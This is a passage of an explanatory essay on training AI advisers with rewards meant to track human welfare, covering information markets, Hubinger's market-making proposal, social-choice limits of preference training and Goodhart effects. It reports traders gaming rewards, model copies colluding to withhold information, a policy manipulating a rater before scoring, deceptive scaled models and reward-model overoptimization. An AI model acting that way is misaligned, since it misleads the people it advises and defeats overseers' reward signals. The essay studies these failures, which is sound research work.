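Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the agent ask the market whether a piece of information is worth buying. While the agent considers the survey, it posts this question about it, and another seller can offer the fact about the taxis. An ideal agent that had seen both would refuse the survey alone even if it were free, but would pay up to 0.044 for the two together.

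The result depends on what the agent remembers. In the simplest version, it would use each purchase only for the decision that prompted it. The paper shows how this fails, using the example of a person choosing between raw legumes, rice and boiled legumes. Raw legumes are toxic, rice is unhealthy, and boiled legumes are best. Sellers offer the agent two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. While choosing between these, the agent learns from a further offer that boiling removes the toxins. If it can't tell the person this, its best option is to pass on only the warning about legumes, and the person eats rice.

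Under their recursive inspection protocol, the agent keeps everything it buys. It starts at the deepest level, where it can see every offer, and decides which of the last offers to buy. It forgets the ones it rejects, takes its purchases up a level and decides again. The final choice draws on all the purchases and nothing else, so the person would hear about boiling.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, before seeing any offers, a buyer should expect to do at least as well under this protocol, after paying for information, as under any other protocol with the same memory limits. The proof covers a fixed number of levels and an ideal buyer, who updates beliefs perfectly and can assign probabilities to the offers that might appear. It doesn't guarantee the best choice given all the information on sale. In hindsight, the buyer would always have preferred to make the same choice without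 paying for the reasons.

The proof also takes the offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will provide the missing context. Real agents aren't ideal either, as the effect of option order in the Information Bazaar showed. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a server that runs the protocol, but they don't report testing whether it helps buyers make better choices.

### Paying a model to change a prediction

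A developer training a single assistant can't count on a rival seller to reveal what the assistant leaves out. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposed rewarding a second model for doing so.

The first model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will answer yes to some question after reading all the arguments. The second, the trader, writes an argument to move that estimate. The predictor revises it, the trader tries again, and they continue until the estimate stops moving. The person then reads everything the trader wrote and gives a final probability, p*. If the predictor's estimate in round t was p_t, training uses

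predictor's penalty: −p* ln(p_t) − (1 − p*) ln(1 − p_t)

trader's reward: |p_{t+1} − p_t|

The predictor's penalty is smallest when its estimate equals the person's final view. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

In the car example, an inexperienced predictor might go from 0.1 to 0.4 when the trader cites the survey, then to 0.2 when the trader mentions the taxis. The trader would earn 0.3 and then 0.2. Over many similar questions, the predictor should learn to start at 0.2, where people end up, so that the survey no longer moves it. Hubinger compares the trader's arguments to actions in a market where a trader can influence the event being bet on. Such a trader profits from any action that makes the current price wrong, so a stable price already reflects every action the trader could take.

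The proposal resembles an older one by the researcher Katja Grace, who suggested buying truth from a liar by paying the liar each time the buyer changes their mind. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, concluded that this would fail because a liar who plans ahead can split information into tiny pieces and collect more. Hubinger therefore requires a myopic trader, which maximizes only its reward for the current round and so has no incentive to save information for later.

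### Would the prediction settle on the truth?

Commenters on the post doubted that it would. One pointed out that a trader earns nothing once the predictor has settled on the truth, and may do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the question is how many coins in a very long row landed heads. Each argument can reveal one coin, and the person counts every unrevealed coin as half a head. If the trader reveals coins at random, the predictor can't foresee which ones will be revealed, so each argument moves the predictor's estimate by about half a head, and the trader always earns something. Hubinger replied that a trader that takes into account how its choices affect the predictor's training isn't myopic in the intended sense. The commenter thought that training would produce such a trader anyway. Hubinger suggested extra checks to enforce myopia, but conceded that nobody knew whether they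 would work.

The same commenter thought market making would be slow on long calculations. A person who can add only two numbers at a time would need about a thousand arguments to verify the sum of a thousand numbers. Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, could take about ten steps, because the debaters can repeatedly halve the part of the list in dispute. Hubinger answered that the trader could cite the predictor's own answers. If the predictor already gives the correct sum for each half, the person has only one addition to check.

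But this requires people to trust answers they can't verify, and mistakes could then support each other. The predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8 might rest on its claim that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. The two agreed that the method needs questions that break down into smaller ones. Sums do, but it isn't clear that a question like whether to involve a sister in a loan does.

A settled opinion can also be wrong. One commenter imagined an argument that makes the reader run out of the room, after which nothing the trader writes can change the outcome. More plausibly, a false argument could be more persuasive than its rebuttal. Hubinger accepted that this could happen, as in debate, and hoped that later versions of the trader could question earlier ones and expose their lies.

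Another commenter asked what the predictor would do if an educated person in 1690 wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea, which people still argue about. Many questions about how to live well are probably more like this one than like arithmetic. If all the training questions settled within a few rounds, nobody can be sure how the predictor would treat one that takes centuries. Hubinger guessed that scaling up then-current methods would produce a model that deceived its users.

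### Market making among language models

Experiments so far have tested whether language models can play the two roles, but none has trained them with the rewards. Holmes built a toy version for a 2024 course, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, and found that open models could take part, but did not train them with reinforcement learning.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger test with 16 models, each playing both predictor and trader. The predictor gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. The trader then had one sentence to move the probability as far as possible, and was told not to make anything up. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers used five sets of questions, all with two possible answers and an accepted correct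 one. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the first prediction to the last, in percentage points.

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

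The paper prints −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but its figures for the five models average −0.3.

Individual results varied much more than these averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on justice, while OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model lost accuracy on four of the five question sets. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. Medium-sized models tended to gain the most, and Gho and colleagues suggest that large ones had less room to improve. They also report accuracy up to 8 per cent higher than with debate, but give no breakdown of that comparison.

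These gains may not come from the market. The predictor could revise its answer up to nine times, and the researchers did not check whether it would have improved as much by reconsidering on its own. In Hubinger's proposal, the predictor estimates where a person's opinion will settle. This test involved no such person, and the predictor estimated the correct answer instead, so the results provide little evidence about questions that have no accepted answer.

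A developer needs a reward that is higher for telling the truth than for arguing persuasively for a falsehood, which is not quite the same as accuracy. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) measures this difference by having a model argue for the true answer and, separately, for a false one, and recording the probability the judge gives the answer each time. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after the first argument and the false one 0.6 after the second, the advantage of truth is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29.

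Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried several methods on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small language model as the judge. Debate gave truth the largest advantage. A simplified version of RLHF, in which the judge read one argument and rated it, did no better than rewarding the model for agreeing with what the judge already thought. Letting the judge question a single adviser did even worse, apparently because the conversation gave the adviser more chances to mislead the judge. A buyer who deals with only one seller may face a similar risk. The researchers listed market making among the competing methods but did not test it.

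### Scoring each contribution in hindsight

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend Hubinger's idea from yes-or-no questions to any decision. Recursive inspection suits sellers who already have the information, but a model in training has to generate it, which is expensive. They therefore use copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, which take turns to add information until a copy expects no profit from adding more. After each turn, the evaluator notes what she would now do. At the end, she uses everything she has heard to judge how much each turn improved her choice. The reward for turn n is

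R_n = E[ U(a_n) − U(a_{n−1}) − c_n | everything said ]

where a_n is the action she would have taken after turn n, U is how good that action is for her, and c_n is the cost of the contribution.

If the first copy cites only the survey and the second adds that it covered taxis, the first earns −0.047 and the second 0.092. The first copy would have earned 0.044 by mentioning both facts. Copies could still gain by agreeing not to mention the taxis. The evaluator would then end up at 0.4, and the copies would earn 0.311 in total. A further copy could break the agreement and earn 0.092, so the designer must not fix the number of turns in advance.

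Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that in equilibrium, when every copy responds as profitably as it can to the others, the first copy says something that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest stay silent. If several statements qualify, the first copy picks the one that seems most valuable to the evaluator when she hears it. The proof assumes that she draws the right conclusions from what she hears and can put a number on how good each action would be. That is easy for a forecast with a scoring rule, but much harder for the borrower's decision about his sister.

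Even then, the copies may withhold the most useful information. The paper's abstract example again fits the loan. At first the borrower believes that signing is worth 1 to him and repairing the old car is worth 0. One fact reverses those values, a second fact that is cheap to produce refutes the first, and a third refutes the second. Repairing the car really is better, but the third fact costs 100 to produce. A copy that stated the first fact would lose 1 when another copy refuted it, and could defend it only by spending 100. So no copy mentions the first fact, and the borrower signs the loan.

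Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this failure and hope to prove that the resulting loss never exceeds the cost of defending the right information. In this example, that guarantee would allow a loss of up to 100 on a decision where only 1 is at stake.

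## What must be true for these rewards to measure welfare?

The proofs about information markets take for granted that a buyer can put a number on how good each action would be for her. A reward for advice that affects several people has to do this for all of them and then combine the numbers. Five conditions must hold before such a reward ranks replies as welfare does:

1. The reward takes in everyone whom a reply affects. If it leaves someone out, training can raise it by shifting costs onto that person.
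2. The verdicts reflect people's informed interests. If they reflect momentary approval, training produces replies that people like on first reading.
3. The strengths of different people's interests are comparable. If not, a mild preference can outweigh a serious harm, or whoever uses the most extreme numbers can outweigh everyone else.
4. The aggregation rule makes the right trade-offs. If not, the policy will sacrifice the wrong people even when the panel knows exactly how each of them would fare.
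5. The signal stays valid once the AI acts on it. If not, a reward that ranked the untrained model's replies correctly may misrank the ones it learns to write.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. Even perfectly calibrated scores for the sister don't help her if she isn't on the panel. Some errors are harmless, though. If a panel averages its scores, simulated borrowers who overrate every reply by two points will train the same policy as accurate ones.

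### Who is affected, and what are they judging?

Korinek and Balwit give an example of a system that fails only the condition on who counts. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. He learns that it is making politics more polarised and leaves it running. The model does what he wanted, and its users may enjoy it, but it also harms people who never open the site. A panel of satisfied users would not have detected that harm.

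The list of people affected has no natural end. The loan affects the borrower, his wife and his sister, but also her children, the lender and other customers who pay more when borrowers default. Korinek and Balwit's ideal is a system that serves a social welfare function covering everyone it affects. They consider this unattainable in practice and fall back on a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. An answer that is worse for all three family members is a bad one, whatever weight each of them deserves. In most hard cases, including this loan, an answer is better for some people and worse for others, so ranking the answers requires weights.

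Uninformed verdicts do less damage when the mistakes are random. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what a reward model learns when raters are influenced by "hidden context", which is anything the model can't see, such as a rater's income, mood or instructions. It proves that if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every reply, the learned scores still rank replies by their average utility. With enough raters, random mistakes caused by tiredness therefore need not spoil the reward.

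Adding raters can't correct a mistake that most of them share, such as overlooking what 24 per cent interest will cost. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment made that kind of mistake when they highly rated an assistant that had left them worse off.

### What a comparison leaves out

A rater who compares two replies reports which one is better, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. It could mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of its users have high incomes, and reading about the grant lowers their welfare by 1 unit each but raises the other users' welfare by 20 units each. Mentioning the grant then raises average welfare by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units. But in 80 per cent of comparisons the rater prefers the reply that leaves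 it out, so training teaches the chatbot to stop mentioning it.

They also show that preference training in such cases follows the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Given unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any score, the learned scores rank replies by how often each one beats the others. In the loan example, A wins four of its six comparisons, B three and C two, so preference training would put A first even though B has the highest average utility. No method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, because populations with different averages can produce identical data.

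The Borda count also depends on which replies are compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that near-copies of a reply can change the scores. If the candidates for the loan question included three slightly clumsier versions of C, which everyone ranked just below the original, C would win 73 per cent of its comparisons and overtake A at 67 per cent, although nobody's interests would have changed. This is a practical concern because language models produce many rewordings of the same answer.

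Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The hidden context was which instruction a rater had followed. They tested the models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher on 3.7 per cent of these prompts, compared with 25.1 per cent for a model trained on both kinds of comparison. They then trained a model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, which shows where raters disagree. Judging replies by the bottom of that range instead of the middle cut the figure from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't measure average welfare. If dislike dominates the bottom of the range, the rule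 would also discourage the chatbot from mentioning the Pell Grant, a mention that most users mildly dislike and a few badly need.

### How much welfare can this cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the loss. They assume that each user's utility for a reply lies between 0 and 1, and that users choose between replies according to the formula RLHF assumes for raters, with the gap in scores replaced by s times the gap in the user's own utilities. The number s measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At s = 5, a user picks the better of two replies 73 per cent of the time if they differ by 0.2, and 99 per cent of the time if they differ by 1. Distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no training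 method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

This is about 1.08 at s = 1, 2.5 at s = 5 and 5 at s = 10.

The proof constructs a population in which the best reply can't be identified from users' comparisons. When s = 5, for example, 2.5 per cent of users could value one special reply at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining users value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.01. Every reply then wins half of its comparisons, even though the special reply has an average utility of about 0.025 and every other reply has an average utility of just under 0.01.

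This happens because the probability curve is steep near the middle and flat at the ends. A utility difference of 0.01 moves the probability about 1.25 percentage points away from 50%, which is 125 points per unit of utility. A difference of 1 moves it only 49 points. Each unit of utility therefore counts about two and a half times as much for someone with only a slight preference.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. At s = 5, its distortion is between 2.5 and 6.4 with no limit on how far the policy can move from the starting model. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in s. This can happen when the reward model has learned mostly from comparisons with a popular reply that the starting model almost never writes. The policy is then trained to choose between two other replies that raters seldom compared, and the reward model may rank those two in the wrong order.

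Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative with no reward model, achieves the minimum in both cases. It trains a policy whose replies would win at least half of their comparisons with those of any other policy allowed to drift equally far.

These are worst cases, and real losses may be much smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against held-back ratings. For the group that Nash learning served worst, the best single mix of coffees would have given 28 per cent more welfare, measured by the ratings. A method that serves different mixes to different groups reduced this gap to 8 per cent. That method helps when each person drinks their own coffee, but it doesn't help the sister, because the reply that the borrower receives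 affects them both.

The formula treats wavering between replies as a sign that people care less, so it can't measure how strongly they care when they always choose the better reply. By Lambert's rule of thumb, AI judges are more consistent than people, so their comparisons may carry even less information about what matters most. The analysis also gives every user the same s, so a careless rater with a great deal at stake would look like someone who barely cares.

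### Asking for more than a choice

Collecting more from each person can recover some of the information that comparisons lose. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong, opposite preferences, which is a serious problem for any rule that protects the worst-off. Two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different types of people, under certain assumptions about how their preferences vary. The time someone takes to choose also carries information. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests asking whether a preference is strong or weak, which is easier than giving it a number, and notes that many datasets already record this.

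Simulated panels have an advantage over human raters here because a simulated sister can answer a thousand comparisons without getting bored, or score replies directly. A model fitted to her scores by ordinary regression learns the average score for each reply, even when hidden context affects the scores. But her scores are useful only if they match how much the real sister would mind, and the digital twins that Peng and colleagues built varied less than the people they simulated.

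### Whose data changes the outcome?

Average welfare also depends on who supplies the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes each option by a list of features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. If the training questions resemble the ones the model will face in use, anonymous RLHF then has the same expected effect on everybody's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery randomly picks one of the raters who answered it and follows that rater's choice. A group that supplies 60 per cent of the answers in effect decides 60 per cent of the cases, however much the others have at stake.

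The paper also calculates how total welfare would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one rater's answer to one question. The change equals the difference between the rater's and the model's probabilities of choosing an option, multiplied by how much welfare responds when training pushes the model towards that option on that question. Suppose the model recommends a family guarantee in 70 per cent of cases. Extra weight on a rater who also chooses it 70 per cent of the time changes nothing. Extra weight on a rater who chooses it only 20 per cent of the time moves the model away from guarantees, which raises welfare if the guarantors lose more than the borrowers gain.

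RLHF makes these effects average to zero across the training data. With the best possible weighting, each effect would be zero. If any are not, the developer could increase welfare by reweighting its existing data. To do so, it would need a record of who gave each answer, which is lost when answers are pooled anonymously.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the size of the problem from four sets of real choices. They inferred each participant's utilities from their answers, then compared the best achievable average utility with the average when a randomly chosen participant decides. RLHF approaches the second average when raters reliably pick what they prefer and each supplies the same share of answers to every question. The loss in average utility was 15.7 per cent for allocating kidneys, 26.0 per cent for chatbot replies, 31.0 per cent for distributing donated food and 41.8 per cent for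 trolley problems, which ask whom to save in an unavoidable accident. The loss was larger where participants were more evenly divided.

Maximising average welfare also left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies worse off than if the model had chosen at random. A policy can instead guarantee each person a minimum level of welfare. This lowered the average, and the drop came from the small number of people whom the minimum protected.

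The percentages are only as accurate as the fitted utilities. The fit assigns larger utilities to people who choose more consistently, so someone who cares deeply but finds the choices difficult counts for less. The utilities also reflect what people chose, even if they were poorly informed.

### Does reason require adding up?

Wojtowicz and colleagues use a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to justify maximising a weighted sum. The theorem concerns choices between gambles, which reveal how strong one person's preferences are relative to each other. In the loan example, the sister scores answers A, B and C at 1, 4 and 5. If those scores are right, she should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of C and a 25 per cent chance of A, because 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4.

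The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility. These are consistency requirements, and they guarantee that some set of numbers, u, represents the person's preferences, with each gamble worth the average of its outcomes.
- Society's preferences between gambles obey the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

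It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, apart from a constant:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + constant

The premises exclude other rules, such as the product and the minimum. Suppose a coin flip will leave the borrower with 8 and his sister with 2, or the other way round, while the alternative gives each of them 5 for certain. Both expect 5 either way, so both are indifferent, and the premises require society to be indifferent too. But the product rule values the coin flip at 16 and the certain outcome at 25, and the minimum rule values them at 2 and 5.

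The theorem may not show that a panel should add up its members' welfare, as a utilitarian would, because the u in it need not measure welfare. Amartya Sen raised this objection, which is the main one, and John Weymark developed it. A person's u represents how they choose between gambles, which depends partly on how they feel about risk. Suppose the borrower and his sister are both cautious, so that each one's u is the square root of their welfare. One outcome gives them welfare of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. A utilitarian prefers the first, with a total of 10 against 8. But the square roots add up to 4 in both cases, so a society that adds up u is indifferent. That society satisfies every premise of the theorem and still gives extra weight to the worse-off.

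A defender of Harsanyi can answer that choices under risk are the best evidence anyone has of how much things matter to people, and that no separate scale of welfare lies behind them. This is a substantial philosophical claim that the mathematics doesn't establish. Even someone who accepts it must still choose the weights, and Pareto indifference alone doesn't rule out a weight of zero. Doubling all the sister's numbers leaves every choice she would make unchanged, but it doubles her influence on the sum unless the designer halves her weight.

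Others reject the premise about society. The economist Peter Diamond argued that when only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it can be fairer than giving it to one of them. If the borrower had two sisters and one had to bear the risk of the guarantee, a weighted sum that treats them alike would give a coin toss the same score as always choosing the younger, but many people would not consider the two options equally good.

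The theorem gives a panel's designer a reason to prefer a sum only if the members' numbers come from choices between gambles and the members agree on the odds. Scores from 1 to 10 meet neither condition without further work. They don't come from choices between gambles, and the members giving them may disagree on the odds, as when a borrower is sure he will never miss a payment and his sister is not.

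### What does willingness to pay measure?

A market in which people bid for what they want also produces a weighted sum, with weights that depend on wealth. Suppose a change would raise someone's welfare by Δu, and each dollar they give up lowers it by λ. The letter λ stands for the marginal utility of money. The most they will pay is the sum p at which the cost cancels the gain:

λp ≈ Δu, so p ≈ Δu / λ

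An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so their λ is smaller. A change might benefit a rich person and harm a poor one.

| | Change in welfare | Welfare per dollar (λ) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich person | +10 | 0.01 | +$1,000 |
| Poor person | −20 | 0.1 | −$200 |
| Total | −10 | | +$800 |

The rich person would pay up to $1,000 for the change, and the poor person would pay up to $200 to prevent it. The change therefore passes in the market, although it lowers total welfare by 10. Each unit of the rich person's welfare counts ten times as much as a unit of the poor person's. Harsanyi's theorem allows such weights because it doesn't specify what the weights should be.

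The formula is an approximation for small sums. It understates the problem for large ones, because each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to people as they run out of money. Even if a guarantee could make the sister lose her house, she couldn't bid more than she has or can borrow.

A reward based on sales gives more weight to people who can pay more, as would the scheme by Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh in which consumers bid for the states of the world they want. Training on such a reward would teach an assistant to favor advice that rich customers value a little over advice that poor customers badly need.

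### When can a transfer repair the result?

Compensation can fix the problem in this example. If the rich person pays the poor person $200, the poor person is no worse off and the rich person is still 8 units ahead. If the payment is $300, the rich person gains 7 units and the poor person gains 10. Economists following Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks approve a change if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. But welfare rises in this example only if the rich person actually pays, and a reward that only adds up bids doesn't transfer any money.

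Redistributing wealth beforehand also works if it makes a dollar equally valuable to both people. If λ were 0.05 for each, the bids would be $200 for the change and $400 against, so the market would reject it. Equal wealth doesn't guarantee that a dollar is equally valuable to both, since someone with a costly illness may need each dollar more than a healthy person with the same savings.

A developer can't redistribute wealth, but it could give every participant, rich or poor, the same budget of artificial credits to spend across many decisions. People could still spend more on the decisions they care about most. But equal budgets give everyone the same total influence, even if some people have more at stake overall. If everything at stake is twice as large for the sister as for her brother, each credit is also worth twice as much to her, so she will bid the same as he does despite her larger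 stakes.

The direct remedy is to multiply each person's dollars by their λ. In the example, this gives 1,000 × 0.01 − 200 × 0.1 = −10, the true change in welfare. But anyone who knows the values of λ has already compared the strength of different people's interests, which the market seemed to make unnecessary.

Effects on people outside the trade are a separate problem, and equal wealth doesn't correct them. Suppose the borrower, his sister and everyone else have a λ of 0.05. The assistant sells him advice that raises his welfare by 10 units and lowers hers by 20. He will pay up to $200, and the price ignores her loss, which is equivalent to $400. The developer could charge the assistant $400 for selling the advice, which requires an estimate of the harm, or let the sister bid to prevent the sale, which requires her to find out about it in time. Korinek and Balwit therefore expect that getting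 an AI to serve both society and its operator will usually take outside intervention, through norms, laws, markets or technical design.

A prediction market on a welfare measure doesn't weight people's welfare by their wealth. Suppose a contract pays according to the combined welfare of the rich person and the poor one. Traders who expect the change to lower the total by 10 will sell, and the price will fall. The rich person's $1,000 benefit affects the payoff only through its effect on their welfare. Wealthy traders can still move the price further than poor ones, but that gives more weight to their forecasts, not to their welfare.

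The market then has every fault of the measure it settles on. A contract on household income again measures only dollars. A contract on a satisfaction survey a year later leaves out people who don't respond and treats one person's 7 as equal to another's. As with delayed approval, traders profit from predicting these distortions. The price may also be a poor guide to what the reply itself causes, because conditional markets refund bets when their condition isn't met.

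### Does it matter that nobody took part?

Some critics would object to a simulated panel even if it met all five conditions, because predicting what a democratic procedure would decide is not a substitute for the procedure. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, apart from the decisions they lead to, and that language models should not automate them. They add that where power is unequal and people disagree deeply, a society needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests.

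This objection holds however accurate the predictions are. Lazar and Manuali review a project that used GPT-4 to write statements about abortion policy and to predict which ones people would support. Of the participants, 84 per cent said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Another project trained models on survey data from Brazil's 2022 election so that each model could stand in for a voter. Even if such a model predicted its voter's choice every time, the voter would not have authorised it, heard the other side or had a chance to change her mind, and she would have no particular reason to accept the result if she lost.

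The reply is that a training signal need not be a political decision. A reward adjusts how an assistant answers, and the borrower can still ignore the answer. Few people would say that checking a monthly payment requires a mandate. A panel used this way is more like an opinion survey than a parliament, so it should be judged by its accuracy.

This reply seems right about individual verdicts but weaker about the panel's design. Someone has to decide whether the sister has a seat, how much her loss counts against her brother's gain, and whether there is a level below which nobody may fall. Those choices settle conflicts of interest, and a widely used assistant would apply them to millions of families who can't easily opt out of the effects, as the sister can't when her brother follows the advice. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, but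 also that developers using ordinary RLHF already make them, unannounced, through their choice of data labelers. If a panel's weights are explicit, people can at least dispute them. A citizens' assembly could set the panel's membership and weights, much as Leike suggests for an AI's general principles.

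## Why can a rising reward stop tracking welfare?

Training an assistant on a panel's scores makes high-scoring replies more common, and this can break the link between score and welfare. It can happen even if the panel has the right members and weights, and its scores track welfare well on the replies the assistant writes today. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern phrased as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is better known than the original by the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

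A rising reward can stop tracking welfare in three ways. First, selecting for a high score partly selects for noise in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only loosely related to ability, so the players' ability is less exceptional than their height. Second, training can push a policy outside the range in which the reward was a good guide. If longer loan advice was usually better in the training data, where nothing ran past a page, a reward model may still give longer advice a higher score at ten pages. Third, the policy can change the judge or the measure itself, for example by persuading the borrower that debt is nothing to worry about before he rates the advice.

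### Selection on noise

Suppose the reward is welfare plus an error, r = w + e, with all three measured from their averages. Let w and e be independent and normally distributed, and let s be the share of the reward's variance that comes from welfare:

s = Var(w) / (Var(w) + Var(e))

The quantity w − s·r has no correlation with r, because the covariance of w and r is Var(w), which equals s·Var(r). For normal variables, this makes it independent of r, so its average is zero at every level of reward. Therefore

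expected welfare at reward r = s × r

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the same formula. If the reward is the average score of k judges, each with error variance 1, and φ is again the correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the average error is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. With a welfare variance of 1 and the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured, s is 0.50 for one judge, 0.69 for nine and 0.72 for infinitely many. If the nine judges' errors were independent, s would be 0.90. Kohli's judges labelled pairs of sentences, so these figures only illustrate how a correlation of that size would affect a welfare panel.

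Noise of this kind exaggerates the gains but doesn't reverse them. A reply that nine judges score 3 points above average is really about 2.06 points better, and one they score 6 points above average is about 4.11 points better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that welfare still rises without limit when the normally distributed error is correlated with welfare, as long as welfare varies more than the error does.

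### What a panel's scores can guarantee

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove limits on how far a search can exploit a panel. A system draws K replies and picks the one with the highest average score. The judges must be on a common scale, and their errors must have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. If v is the variance of the average error in the normal case, the chosen reply's score exceeds its quality by an expected amount of at most

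√(2v log K)

plus any offset that is the same for every reply to that prompt. The chosen reply is also, on average, at most twice this amount worse than the best of the K. For the nine correlated judges, v is 0.459, so the limit on exaggeration is 2.06 points with 100 replies and 2.91 with 10,000. For nine independent judges and 100 replies it is 1.01.

The guarantee also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay equally well behaved after each step. Afrin and Shihab don't claim it covers full training, where the policy and its typical errors keep changing.

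They also prove that disagreement among judges cannot reveal the errors they share. Adding some amount to the supposed quality of a reply and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. If nine judges all overrate advice to borrow by two points, they agree perfectly. No statistic calculated from their scores can distinguish this case from one in which the advice really is two points better, so the developer needs outside evidence.

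Their small test with real judges used 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than its members did alone, and no other way of combining their scores was reliably better than the plain average. Only about 3 per cent of the attempts were correct. The plain average picked a correct attempt for 10 per cent of the problems and missed an available one for another 27 per cent.

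### When further optimisation does harm

Welfare can fall as reward rises if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, a judge might score welfare exactly, except that one reply in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds a bonus. The bonus is unrelated to welfare and varies so widely that it dwarfs every real difference between replies. The table gives the expected welfare of the top-scoring reply under this judge and under the panel of nine, in standard deviations above average.

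| Replies to choose from | Nine judges with normal errors | Perfect judge with a rare glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.08 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.68 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.19 | 0.00 |

With 100 replies, the glitch seldom appears, and this judge does better than the panel. With 10,000, a reply with a bonus almost always wins, and its welfare is no better than that of a reply picked at random. A developer who compared the judge and the panel only on small samples would choose the judge, even though the panel is better on large ones.

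El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024). When welfare has a fixed range and the measure's errors follow a power law, selecting harder on the measure first raises expected welfare and then lowers it back to its starting level. A high overall correlation does little to prevent this. By their rough rule for such errors, a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 is safe for picking the top 14 per cent of candidates, but picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

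RLHF's penalty for drifting from the starting model may not help either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward has heavy tails under the starting model, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no drift. Suppose the starting model writes a reply that earns a reward of 10 million once in a million times. A policy that writes it once in 10,000 times raises the average reward by about 1,000. The drift, as RLHF measures it, is less than 0.0005, and 9,999 users in 10,000 get the same advice as before. If the reward's errors are instead light-tailed and independent of welfare, and welfare has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises welfare without limit.

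Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is reassuring about those models, but a policy trained hard against a panel may find replies that ordinary sampling never produces. Limiting scores to a scale of 1 to 10 rules out the reward of 10 million, but the glitch in the table can still occur if the phrase gets a 10 regardless of the rest of the reply.

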